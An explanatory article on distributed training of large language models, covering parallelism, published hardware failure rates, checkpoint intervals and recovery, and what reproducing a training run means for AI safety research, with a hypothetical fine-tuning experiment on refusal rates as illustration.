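# Distributed training of large AI models: hardware failures, checkpointing and the reproducibility of safety research

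## How is one model trained on thousands of chips, and what would it mean to reproduce the run?

Distributed training spreads the training of one neural network over many computer chips that work at the same time. Developers of large language models depend on it because the models do not fit in one chip's memory and one chip would take far too long to do the arithmetic. They use accelerators, which are chips specialised for neural network arithmetic. The two main kinds are graphics processing units (GPUs), whose best-known maker is NVIDIA, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 16,000 GPUs. More recently, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) described Meta's work on clusters six times that size.

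Machines this large break down, and occasionally a chip computes a wrong number without warning. Even when everything works, two runs with the same settings can produce different models. This matters to AI safety research, where a claim about how models behave may rest on a single training run. If a second run comes out differently, a fault may have stopped one of the runs and the restart changed something, a fault may have altered the numbers without stopping the run, or the difference may be normal variation between runs without faults. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of what a run does when nothing goes wrong.

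### One training step

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts so that the model predicts text better. Each training step uses one batch of text. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on GPU clusters, puts recent batches at 4 to 60 million tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. In the forward pass, the model's layers process the text and produce predictions, and the loss measures how far these are from the actual text. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for each weight, which is the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The optimizer then uses the gradients to update the weights. A full run repeats this step hundreds of thousands of times. The first Llama model, for example, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in batches of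 about 4 million, or about 350,000 steps.

Memory is a problem because each training step has to store more than the model's weights. In the usual mix of number formats, each weight takes 2 bytes for a working copy, 2 for its gradient and 4 for a more precise copy. Adam, a common optimizer, adds 8 more for two running averages, one of past gradients and one of their squares. At 16 bytes per weight, a model with 405 billion weights needs 6,480 gigabytes. NVIDIA's H100 GPU holds 80 gigabytes, so this data alone would fill 81 of them before any text went through the model.

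Engineers also speed up training by making several copies of the model. A data-parallel replica is a group of accelerators that holds one full copy and processes its own share of each batch. In an example from the *Playbook*, the model is small enough for each GPU to be a replica by itself. The batch has 1,024 sequences of about 4,000 tokens, and each GPU has room for two sequences at a time. With 128 GPUs, each one processes two sequences in each of four rounds and adds up the gradients (128 × 2 × 4 = 1,024). With 512 GPUs, a batch of the same size takes one round.

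Each replica now has gradients from its own share of the text only. The replicas combine them in an all-reduce, a communication step that sums values across accelerators and gives every one the result. If there are R replicas and g₁ to g_R are their gradients, every replica ends up with the average:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_R) / R

All the optimizers then apply the same combined gradient g to the same weights, so the copies stay identical. If each chip processes an equal share of the batch, g is mathematically equal to the gradient that a single chip would have computed for the whole batch. On real chips, rounding makes the sum depend slightly on the order of the additions. The all-reduce also spreads errors, because a wrong gradient from one chip enters the sum and reaches every copy of the model.

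### Splitting the model, and why one chip can stop the rest

In data parallelism, engineers copy the whole model. A copy of a large model does not fit on one chip, so they also split each copy across chips. There are several ways to split it.

- Tensor parallelism divides the large matrix multiplications inside a layer, so that several accelerators each compute a part of the same layer. They have to exchange partial results constantly, and engineers therefore try to keep them inside one server.
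- Pipeline parallelism gives successive layers to different accelerators. Small portions of the batch pass from one to the next as on an assembly line, and some chips sit idle while the line fills and empties.
- Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many parallel subnetworks ("experts") and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Different accelerators hold different experts.

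Large runs combine these methods. In the Meta system that Salpekar and colleagues describe, a single replica has thousands of GPUs, and a normal step takes about 20 seconds.

Most large runs use synchronous training, in which all accelerators finish a step and combine their gradients before any starts the next. This keeps the procedure equivalent to training on one big chip, which makes it much easier to reason about, but it also means that the failure of any chip stops the whole run. If a GPU that holds part of a layer fails, its replica cannot complete the forward pass. The other replicas cannot continue either, because the all-reduce that combines the gradients is missing that replica's gradients. The software cannot simply drop the failed GPU, because the usual communication libraries fix the list of participants when the job starts. All the accelerators have to restart, reconnect and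 load the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. A slow chip does less damage, but it still delays every other chip at each step.

### GPU clusters and TPU clusters

In a GPU cluster, the chips sit in servers, often eight to a server, and layers of network switches connect the servers, the racks and sometimes whole buildings. In Meta's network, the delay between two GPUs in different racks of the same zone is 7 times the delay within a rack, and the delay between buildings is 30 times the delay within a rack. Meta therefore keeps each replica inside one building, so that only the gradients exchanged between replicas travel between buildings.

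Each TPU links directly to its nearest neighbours in a torus, a grid whose opposite edges are joined. *How to Think About TPUs* defines a slice as a set of TPUs connected by these fast links; the slower data-centre network runs between slices. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest set of TPUs linked this way, called a pod, had 256 chips in 2017 and 9,216 in the Ironwood generation of 2025. Optical switches join blocks of 64 chips, so operators can replace a block that contains a broken machine with a spare from elsewhere in the pod.

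A difference in software affects reproducibility more directly. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on the chip. On GPUs, several kernels can usually do the same job, and the software may choose among them by timing them and picking the fastest. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the manual of a widely used training framework, warns that this timing test can pick different algorithms on successive runs, even on the same machine. OpenXLA, the project behind the XLA compiler, describes the same problem when XLA compiles programs for GPUs. A slightly warmer chip can shift the timings by microseconds, which is enough for the software to pick a different kernel that adds its numbers in a different order.

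On TPUs, the XLA compiler settles much more in advance. Google's report on its first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), describes a compiler that schedules communication between chips beforehand, with very little variation in the time per step, and calls the training infrastructure "fully deterministic". Jouppi and colleagues list strict repeatability among the design requirements for TPU supercomputers because it helps engineers test the system and detect failures. If two runs of the same program should match exactly, any difference is a sign of a bad chip or a bug. Engineers can also run much GPU software in a deterministic mode, but this isn't the default and is usually slower.

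### What a seed fixes

Training also uses randomness deliberately. *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026) lists three typical places: the shuffling of the data, the initial weights, and dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. The computer generates these "random" values with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same values. When researchers fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller data set, most of the initial weights are already set, so the seed mainly determines the order of the examples.

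A seed does not control which kernels run or the order in which parallel threads add their numbers, so PyTorch does not promise identical results from identical seeds across versions or platforms. NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility*, written for its TAO training toolkit, says to expect identical results only with the same GPU architecture, library versions and number of GPUs, and even then not for every model. Variation that remains when the code, data and seed are all the same is called nondeterminism.

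### Three senses of reproducing a run

Researchers don't agree on what "reproducibility" means. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) found a "bewildering range" of terms, often with conflicting meanings, and noted that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, had swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability". It is safer to state what has to match between the original run and the repeat.

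Let M = T(c, d, s, e) be the model a training run produces, where c is the code and settings, d is the data, s is the seed, and e is everything nobody specified, such as which chips took part and the order in which they added numbers. Let m(M) be whatever the researchers measure on the finished model.

A run is **bitwise reproducible** if repeating it with the same c, d and s gives exactly the same M, which can be checked by comparing the two output files.

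Different seeds give different models, so m(M) has an average and a spread. A result is reproducible in the sense of having **the same distribution over seeds** if a fresh set of seeds gives a similar average and spread, within limits the researchers have stated. Individual runs don't have to match. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), which is about running finished models, recommends this kind of standard for research claims and reserves exact equality for audits and debugging.

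In one sense of reproduction, an independent team writes its own code, chooses its own data, perhaps starts from another model, and reaches the same qualitative conclusion. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls this inferential reproducibility, and *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024) matches it to what the ACM now calls replicability.

### A small alignment experiment

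Suppose a team takes a chat model that refuses nearly all harmful requests and fine-tunes it on 5,000 harmless customer-service dialogues. The team puts 500 harmful requests to the model before and after. The share of harmful answers rises from 2% to 9%, and the team concludes that even harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. (The experiment and its figures are hypothetical.)

The team reruns the training with the same seed, on the same machine in deterministic mode, and gets an identical file and 9% again. Then it tries nine other seeds, and each gives 2% or 3%. The original result was a correct measurement of one unusual model, but exact repeats could not have shown that the model was unusual. *The Order Is The Message* (2026), a study of how the order of training examples affects whether a model learns a general rule, reports a similar case. Its software repeats a run bit for bit in an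 unchanged environment. With one ordering, the model generalised within 700 passes through the data on five of six seeds, but stalled at 20–25% test accuracy on the sixth. Anyone who had run only the sixth seed could have reproduced the failure exactly and misjudged the method.

Exact repetition can also be misleading when evaluators test a model. A language model normally picks each word with some randomness, which evaluators can remove by always taking the most likely word. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that the resulting answer may look stable and harmless even when a real share of the answers the model could give is unsafe.

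Now suppose instead that all ten seeds give between 7% and 11%, with an average of 9%. Another laboratory repeats the work on a different cluster. None of its ten weight files matches the originals, but the average is 9.2% and the spread is about the same. The mismatch does not weaken the claim about fine-tuning. If the 500 requests count as a random sample, each measured rate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points (√(0.09 × 0.91 / 500)), so a one-point difference between two runs means little. Files can also differ when the computed results are identical. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a study of methods for finding interpretable features inside networks, two consecutive runs produced the same scientific numbers, but the result files had different digital fingerprints because of a fault in how the program wrote them.

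Part of an experiment can be exactly reproducible even when the rest is not. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) collected 320 answers from two commercial models with random sampling switched on. Nobody can regenerate those answers exactly, but rerunning the analysis on the saved answers gives byte-identical results. The team in the example could likewise publish its model's answers so that outsiders can check the scoring exactly, even if they can't reproduce the training run.

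A stable distribution of results across seeds may still support a wrong conclusion. Suppose a third team writes its own harmful requests, judges the answers with a different method, and finds that 2% are harmful both before and after fine-tuning. Inspection then shows that the original judge counted polite but useless replies as harmful, and that the fine-tuned model gave more of them. Running the original experiment with more seeds would have reproduced the error. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* reports a similar weakness across machine learning, where conclusions about which algorithm or architecture is best often change when researchers vary the experimental settings.

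The third team might also have found a rise from 1% to 4%. Neither the bits nor the distribution would match the original, since the model and the requests were different. But the result would have supported the claim that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals in a way that rerunning the first team's code could not.

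## How often do large training runs fail, and what breaks?

Companies can count the faults that stop a training run because each stop appears in the logs, and several have published their counts. The best-known count comes from the training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model. According to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the GPU-cluster software company Lablup, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Later records have more detail.

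*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) covers 4 million jobs run over 11 months on two Meta clusters, RSC-1 with about 16,000 GPUs and RSC-2 with about 8,000. Most jobs were small, and hardware faults hit only 0.2% of the jobs on RSC-1. But those jobs took up 18.7% of the running time, because faults are more likely to hit large jobs, which depend on more parts that can break.

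Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a single recurring Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, ByteDance's system for finding faults and restarting jobs. It counts incidents in 778,135 jobs over three months and looks more closely at two long runs on 9,600 GPUs. Lablup's own data come from a much smaller cluster of 63 servers with 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs, used to train a 102-billion-parameter model in late 2025. The operators recorded 17 failure events over 55 days.

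### What breaks

The 32,000-GPU job has the most useful list of causes, since it covers one large run and not a mixture of jobs.

| Reason for the interruption | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 155 | 22.9% |
| Devices on the PCIe bus, which connects GPUs and disks to the rest of the server | 122 | 18.0% |
| Communication timeouts | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU arithmetic units | 50 | 7.4% |
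| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Server maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Operating system kernel faults | 39 | 5.8% |
| System reboots | 38 | 5.6% |
| Invalid numbers or silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Solid-state disks | 30 | 4.4% |
| Everything else | 20 | 2.9% |

Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78% of these interruptions to hardware. *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) puts the share for Llama 3 at more than 70%. The split is uncertain because some rows in the table list symptoms rather than causes. A communication timeout, for example, means a GPU waited too long for others, and Kokolis and colleagues point out that the GPU reporting the timeout may be working perfectly. Another GPU may have crashed or may still be loading data.

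The ranking of causes also varies over time and between clusters. Faulty arithmetic units were once the main cause of interruptions in Meta's large job, but fell to fourth after engineers fixed particular faults and removed misbehaving GPUs more aggressively. On Meta's research clusters, network links and connections to the file system were near the top, although many of the link failures came from a few servers in the summer of 2024. On the B200 cluster, the most common identified cause was errors in NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs in a server, which accounted for 5 of the 17 events. With so few events, that ranking could easily change in the next two months.

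ByteDance's list differs because it covers many kinds of jobs and includes deliberate stops. Errors from CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs, make up 36.1% of the incidents, and engineers' own restarts to change code or data make up 17.3%. Overloaded processors, full memory and full disks are also common. Wan and colleagues also traced some incidents in jobs with more than 2,000 GPUs to their source. Of 62 illegal memory accesses in one month, 41 came from the users' code and 21 from the infrastructure, so an engineer could not tell from the error message alone whether to replace a server or fix a program.

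Predicting these failures is difficult. For ten GPU failures with a known time and location, Lablup compared 751 measurements from the failing server with those from its peers. No measurement stood out consistently, even when the same server failed twice in a similar way.

### Crashes, hangs and slow machines

A crash is the simplest kind of failure. A program exits or a server stops detecting one of its GPUs, and an error message usually identifies the machine. ByteDance typically notices such a failure in about a minute and finds its source in 2 to 15 minutes.

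In a hang, the job stops making progress but doesn't exit, because one GPU has not finished an exchange of data and the others are waiting for it. Hangs made up 9.9% of ByteDance's incidents. The communication software may wait 30 or 60 minutes before it times out, and ByteDance's engineers took more than an hour and a half to diagnose one hang manually.

Meta finds the responsible chip by working out which GPUs are waiting for which others. If eight GPUs share the work on one layer and one stalls, the other seven wait for its partial result. The GPUs that hold the next layers wait for the output of all eight, and the other data-parallel replicas wait for gradients in the all-reduce. The diagnostic software collects a record of these exchanges from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds. It first builds a graph of the exchanges and follows it from the all-reduce back to the exchange among the eight,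 which isn't waiting for any other exchange. It then builds a graph of the GPUs in that exchange. The chip to inspect is the one that has not joined, or has joined but made no progress.

Salpekar and colleagues tested the method by deliberately causing about 1,500 hangs in jobs with hundreds of GPUs. The software identified the right server in 97.8% of cases and otherwise included it in a short list of possible servers. Because the team planted these faults in jobs far smaller than the real one, accuracy may be lower for unfamiliar faults at full scale.

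ByteDance uses a less exact comparison. When a job hangs, its software collects a stack trace from each training process, which lists the functions the process is currently running. Most healthy processes have the same trace. The software finds the parallel group that the outliers have in common and replaces every machine in it. This can mean removing eight machines when only one or two are faulty. Wan and colleagues accept the waste because a more careful search would leave almost 10,000 GPUs idle. In one case they removed six machines, and several days of testing afterwards showed that two had defective GPU cores.

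Slow machines are harder to notice because the job still runs, possibly without any error, and every GPU looks equally slow. Meta's software looks for the GPU that spends the least time in the exchanges. The slow GPU arrives last, when all the others are already waiting, so the exchange can finish immediately.

Ordinary health checks often miss this problem. *Guard*, a paper on slow machines in large clusters, explains that they mainly test whether a GPU works correctly, not how fast it runs. Its method monitors speed during training and tests servers before they join a job, which the paper reports reduced the variation in step time between runs from 20% to 1%. On the B200 cluster, operators noticed slow servers only by comparing speeds across sessions, and then excluded those servers from later sessions.

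Lablup also cites two surveys of production clusters that disagree on what slows jobs down. Wu and colleagues found slow components in 59% of jobs with 512 to 1,024 GPUs, with an average delay of about 35%. Lin and colleagues found slow workers in 42.5% of jobs but attributed the slowness mostly to uneven division of the work and pauses in the software. Sometimes a run is slow even though no single machine is at fault. Loading the data for the B200 run took more than eight hours with 60 servers, although tests with two to four had shown no problem. The servers were sending the storage system too many small requests, and after engineers reorganised the files and adjusted the storage, loading took less than eight minutes.

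A slow machine delays a synchronous run without changing its arithmetic. A crash or hang also leaves the arithmetic unchanged until the job stops, so it can affect the model only through the restart.

### Why more chips mean more failures

Mean time to failure (MTTF) is the average running time before a fault interrupts a job. Suppose a job needs N parts, each of which fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour, and the failures are independent. One part survives for t hours with probability e^(−λt). The job survives only if all the parts do:

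P(no failure in t hours) = (e^(−λt))^N = e^(−Nλt)

The average time to the first failure is therefore 1/(Nλ), so doubling the number of parts halves it. A server that fails once in 400 days is quite reliable, but a job that needs 4,000 of them will stop ten times a day on average.

If this rule held exactly and all servers were equally reliable, the number of failures per 1,000 servers per day would be the same at every scale. The next table converts the published counts to that unit, at eight GPUs per server. The ByteDance rates are rough because the run lengths are known only to the month.

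| Job or cluster | GPUs | Events counted | Per 1,000 servers per day | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 cluster | 480 in use | 23 abnormal terminations | 7.1 | 56 hours |
| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600 | 155 incidents, without manual restarts | about 1.4 | 14 hours |
| ByteDance, mixture-of-experts model | 9,600 | 94 incidents, without manual restarts | about 2.6 | 8 hours |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 unexpected interruptions | 3.8 | 3.1 hours |
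| Meta, later job | about 32,000 | 678 interruptions | 2.3 | 2.6 hours |
| Meta, RSC-1 | jobs above 128 | failures traced to infrastructure | 6.5 | depends on job size |
| Meta, RSC-2 | jobs above 128 | failures traced to infrastructure | 2.3 | depends on job size |

The jobs differ in size by a factor of more than 60, but their rates differ by a factor of only five, so the number of chips explains much of the difference in how often jobs stop. Part of the remaining difference comes from what each company counted. For example, the 23 terminations on the B200 cluster include some by operators, and counting only the 17 recorded failure events would give a rate of 4.9.

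The rule's assumptions are also only roughly true. The rate on RSC-1 moved between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day within a year, as bugs appeared and engineers fixed them. A new health check could also raise the rate by exposing failures that nobody had noticed. Failures are also not independent. Seven servers caused all 37 interruptions in the row for invalid numbers and silent corruption, and one 1,024-GPU job on Meta's research clusters failed and restarted 35 times.

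### Two figures that do not fit

Kokolis and colleagues give an MTTF of 7.9 hours for jobs with 1,024 GPUs and 1.8 hours for jobs with 16,384. With sixteen times as many GPUs, the MTTF should fall from 7.9 hours to about 30 minutes. The 1.8 hours is higher partly because it is a projection from the fitted RSC-1 rate of 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day, whereas they present the 7.9 hours as an observation. The largest jobs they observed had about 4,000 GPUs.

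The observed 7.9 hours for 1,024-GPU jobs still conflicts with the fitted rate, which predicts about 29 hours for a job of that size (128 servers). Yet the paper reports that the fit closely matches RSC-1 data for jobs of 4 to 512 servers. It also gives an MTTF of around 10 hours at about 4,000 GPUs, longer than its figure for jobs a quarter of that size. The 7.9 hours would fit the line at about 3,700 GPUs, so a labelling error is possible, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, and the 7.9-hour figure is a poor basis for extrapolation. The projection for 16,384 GPUs is at least the right order of magnitude, since Llama 3 ran for 3.1 hours between unexpected interruptions on newer GPUs.

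Salpekar and colleagues state that 100,000 GPUs have one interruption every 18 minutes. They call this figure an estimate in one place and production data in another, and do not reconcile it with the rate in their own 32,000-GPU job. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 100,000 GPUs (12,500 servers) would have about 29 a day, or one every 50 minutes. The older RSC-1 rate of 6.5 gives almost exactly 18 minutes, so the figure may come from there, though neither paper makes the connection.

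Other estimates fall in between. Erben and colleagues, whom Lablup cites, expect a failure about every 30 minutes at this scale. Quirk and colleagues' planning figures for newer 72-GPU racks are one failure per 20,000 hours for each two-GPU tray and one per 10,000 hours for the shared parts of each rack. With all 100,000 GPUs in use, this would mean a failure about every 23 minutes. New hardware may well fail more often than a mature cluster, so 18 minutes isn't implausible, but the published data aren't enough to establish it.

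The case against ordinary synchronous training depends heavily on which failure rate is used. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that a 10-minute restart every 18 minutes leaves only 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time. With a failure every 50 minutes, the same restart would leave 80%. They calculate that their own method, in which healthy replicas continue while a failed one recovers, would also reach 80% with a failure every 18 minutes.

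### How much time the failures cost

Effective training time is the share of elapsed time in which a run makes progress that is not later lost. Meta reports 95–97% for its 32,000-GPU job. The job was interrupted about every 2.6 hours, so it lost roughly 5 to 8 minutes per interruption. ByteDance reports up to 97% for its three-month run on 9,600 GPUs. Google uses the related term goodput. Jouppi and colleagues report goodput of 97% for the first Gemini and 93% for Gemini 2.5, which Google trained at a larger scale.

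These percentages count different things. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that TPUs were computing for 93.4% of the run, but about 4.5% of the steps they computed were repeats or rollbacks. If these steps took as long as the rest, new steps took up only about 89% of the time (0.934 × 0.955). ByteDance, by contrast, counts repeated work as lost. Hardware failures also interrupted Google's run several times an hour, but the system could usually continue with fewer chips after less than a minute. Google still counts time with fewer chips as computing time, although the run is then about 3% slower.

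The 44% that Meta calculated for 100,000 GPUs accounts only for restart time, not for the steps the job would have to repeat. Kokolis and colleagues include the time a job spends queueing for machines, which matters on a shared research cluster but hardly at all on a dedicated one. Quirk and colleagues used a model to estimate 66–69% for a cluster of about 74,000 GPUs. Their estimate also counts the spare GPUs that sit idle in case others fail, and leaving these out would give a higher percentage for the same cluster.

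None of these measures includes the speed of the computation, so a run with a slow machine can have an effective training time of 97% and still take far longer than it should.

### One server for one day

Academic safety research usually works at a much smaller scale, for instance by fine-tuning a model on one server with eight GPUs for a day. The chance that a fault interrupts such a run is 0.23%, or about 1 in 430, at the rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, and 0.7% at the B200 cluster's rate. Small jobs on Meta's research clusters failed more often than the large-job rate would suggest. Eight-GPU jobs there had an observed mean time to failure of 47.7 days, which implies about a 2% chance of interruption for a one-day run. Kokolis and colleagues attribute the higher rate mostly to experimental use that caused failures in groups.

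An experiment with ten seeds, each taking a day, has a 2% to 19% chance of at least one interruption. A university server without Meta's health checks could fail more often, but a stopped run is easy to notice and takes at most a day to repeat. If two of the ten models behave differently, an interruption is therefore unlikely to be the reason, and researchers can usually rule it out by checking the logs.

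Researchers are more likely to lose a run for reasons other than hardware failure. On the RSC-1 cluster, 23.7% of jobs ended because the program reported an error, and the scheduler stopped another 9.8% to make room for higher-priority jobs. These stops matter for reproducibility if the researcher resumes the job from a checkpoint instead of starting again.

A safety team may fine-tune a model whose original training was interrupted far more often than the team's own run. The largest Llama 3 model came from a run with hundreds of interruptions, so anyone who starts from its weights relies on Meta having saved and restored the training state correctly each time.

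## How does a run save its state and recover?

After a fault, a synchronous run goes back to its last checkpoint and repeats the steps taken since. The time lost depends on how often the software writes a checkpoint and how long a restart takes. Whether the run then continues as it would have without the fault depends on what the checkpoint contains.

### What a checkpoint contains

A checkpoint has to hold everything that affects the next training step. Besides the weights, this means:

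- The optimizer state. Without Adam's running averages, the first updates after a restart would differ in size and direction from those of an uninterrupted run.
- The step number and the position in the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate scales each update, and developers usually lower it gradually during training. A run that resumed at the wrong position would change its weights too much or too little.
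- The random-number state, which records how far the generator has got since it started from the seed.
- The place in the data. Meta's engineers require that a run neither skip a batch nor train on it twice. The system that Salpekar and colleagues describe therefore records each GPU's place in the data at every step, although it writes the weights to storage only every 100 steps.

Training with Adam needs 16 bytes per weight, but a checkpoint has to keep only 12 of them, 4 for the precise copy of the weight and 8 for the running averages. It can omit the gradients, which the optimizer has already used, and the 2-byte working copy, which the software can recreate by rounding the precise one. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* also uses 12 bytes per weight in its estimates. At that size, a model with 70 billion parameters has a checkpoint of about 840 gigabytes, since the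 other items in it are small by comparison.

The published weights of such a model, at 2 bytes each, take up only 140 gigabytes. Researchers can run or fine-tune the model from that file, but they can't resume the original training exactly.

### Writing and loading it

In a blocking save, all the chips wait until the storage system has received the whole checkpoint. Saving 840 gigabytes would take 84 seconds at 10 gigabytes per second, and less than half a second at 2 terabytes per second, the bandwidth that Epoch AI gives for Llama 3.

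In an asynchronous save, the chips copy their state to ordinary computer memory and continue training while the CPUs send the copy to storage. The whole copy has to come from the same step. This is fairly easy because the weights change only when the optimizer runs, so they can be copied during the next forward and backward pass. If copying takes longer than that, parts of the copy will come from different steps. *GoCkpt* (2025) spreads the save over several steps and uses gradients to help with this mismatch. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) calls the time a save delays training its "exposed" time. A save can run in the background for minutes but delay training by only a few seconds.

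Large runs also use sharded checkpoints, in which each chip writes only the part of the state it holds. All the data-parallel replicas have the same weights, so in Meta's system only one replica writes them. Loading is slower because every replica needs a copy. Epoch AI estimates that the Llama 3 run could write its 4,860-gigabyte checkpoint in about 2.5 seconds, but that loading a copy into all 128 replicas would take about 5 minutes.

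An in-memory checkpoint avoids the storage system by keeping a copy of the run's state in another machine's memory. This checkpoint is lost only if both machines fail before the software makes a new copy. For 1,000 GPUs training for 60 days with two copies, Epoch AI calculates one such loss in 533 runs, but its formula and stated inputs give about one in 32,000. Both figures assume that machines fail independently. A power cut to a whole rack could destroy both copies at once.

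It is also unclear how much GPU memory is free for these copies. Epoch AI notes that Llama 3's checkpoint took up only 4 of the 80 gigabytes on each GPU, but gradients and intermediate results also need space. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026), which describes a system for restarting failed jobs on the same hardware, reports that large training jobs often use more than 90% of GPU memory. Many systems therefore keep the copies in the servers' ordinary memory. Operators still need checkpoints in storage for power cuts and for maintenance, which accounted for many of the 47 planned interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3's training.

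To load a sharded checkpoint onto a different number of chips, the software has to reassemble each matrix and divide it again. For example, if eight chips each saved 2,000 rows of a 16,000-row matrix and only four chips are available after the restart, each of the four needs 4,000 rows. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points to universal checkpointing, which makes the saved state independent of how the engineers split the model. The weights keep their values, but any random-number states and data positions saved separately for each chip no longer match the new set of chips.

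Operators of large runs usually prefer to keep the number of chips constant. Lao, Gao and colleagues warn in *TrainMover* (2026) that even a small change in how chips share the model can slow training or exceed the available memory. Companies therefore keep spare machines. Alibaba reserves 6% of its GPUs as backup, and Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in a cluster of 24,000.

### How often to save

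If the software saves too often, the run loses time to saving. If it saves too rarely, each failure destroys more work. Let C be the time for which each save delays training, M the mean time to failure, and τ the training time between saves. Saving then costs a share C/τ of the training time. A failure is about equally likely at any point between two saves, so on average it destroys τ/2 of work, and this happens once every M. The total share lost is

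L(τ) = C/τ + τ/(2M)

The loss is smallest where its derivative, −C/τ² + 1/(2M), equals zero:

τ = √(2CM)

At this interval, the run loses equal fractions of its time to saving and to repeated work, and together they add up to √(2C/M). Young published the formula for the interval in 1974 in *A first order approximation to the optimum checkpoint interval*. Engineers call it the Young-Daly interval because Daly later refined the formula.

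If a save takes 30 seconds and the job fails every 3 hours on average, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 30 × 10,800) ≈ 805 seconds, or about 13 minutes. The run then loses √(2 × 30 / 10,800) ≈ 7.5% of its time to saving and repeated work. A 5-minute restart after each failure would add another 2.8%.

The share of time lost grows with the square root of the time each save takes, so saves have to be four times as fast to halve the loss. Kokolis and colleagues estimate that for a job with 12,000 GPUs on Meta's RSC-1 cluster to spend 90% of its time on useful training, either each save would have to take about 10 seconds or the failure rate would have to fall from 6.5 to about 1 per 1,000 servers per day. At a rate of 6.5, a job with 5-minute saves would lose about 26% of its time by the formula, not counting restarts.

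The exact interval matters much less. If a team saves at k times the best interval, the loss grows by a factor of (k + 1/k)/2, which is 1.67 for k = 3 and 1.06 for k = 1.4. Lablup first saved at about three times the best interval on its B200 cluster and later at 1.4 times, or every 81.5 minutes. It calculates a loss of 1.82% for the later interval, against a minimum of 1.72%. The formula assumes that a failure destroys half an interval of work on average. This was roughly true on Lablup's cluster, where the 23 abnormal terminations destroyed an average of 0.98 hours of work, close to half of the 2.2-hour interval used in the first phase.

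*Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on the trillion-parameter model Ling-1T, derives the same formula and gives the model's saving interval as 48 minutes. An academic team with one eight-GPU server can save far less often. If each save takes 30 seconds and the mean time to failure is 47.7 days, as it was for small jobs on Meta's research clusters, the best interval is 4.4 hours. A team whose scheduler often stops jobs to make room for others should save more frequently.

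### When a failure comes every 18 minutes

Meta's figures for 100,000 GPUs are 18 minutes between failures, which is uncertain, and 10 minutes for a restart. At those rates, restarts alone would take up more than half of the time. The formula has no term for restarts, so with 30-second saves it gives an interval of 4.2 minutes between saves and a loss of only 24%, which overstates the time left for useful training at 76%. Leaving out restarts hardly matters when failures are days apart.

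The formula also assumes that the interval is much shorter than the time between failures and that no failure happens during a restart. Here, the chance of another failure during a 10-minute restart is 1 − e^(−10/18), or 43%. Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, allowed for such failures. If R is the restart time and T the training time that the job would need without saves or failures, the total time is approximately

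T_total = M · e^(R/M) · (e^((τ + C)/M) − 1) · T/τ

With the figures above, the best interval is 3.9 minutes, and the run spends 45% of its time on useful work. The simple formula's interval was still close to this, but it greatly underestimated the lost time. Daly also simulated a harder case, with failures every 15 minutes, 10-minute restarts and 5-minute saves. The simple model failed completely there, while the fuller one matched the simulation almost exactly.

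Daly's equation also shows why better checkpointing can't solve the problem. The restart time appears only in the factor e^(R/M), which multiplies the total run time however often the job saves. Even if saves took no time and the job never lost any work, only e^(−10/18), or 57%, of the time would be useful.

Other formulas treat failures during a restart differently. *MoFa* (2025), a method for predicting training speed, counts a full restart for every failure, even one that interrupts another restart. Lee and colleagues use a formula that counts the time between failures only while the system is running. The table applies each method to the same case.

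| Calculation | What it includes | Useful time |
|---|---|---|
| Young's formula | Saving and repeated work | 76% |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Restarts only | 44% |
| *MoFa* | All three, with a full restart for every failure | 31% |
| Daly | All three, with failures that can interrupt a restart | 45% |
| Lee and colleagues | All three, with no failures during a restart | 53% |

Meta's 44% and Daly's 45% are close only by coincidence, since Meta's figure leaves out the time spent saving checkpoints and repeating lost work. In every calculation that includes restarts, the cluster would waste about half its time or more.

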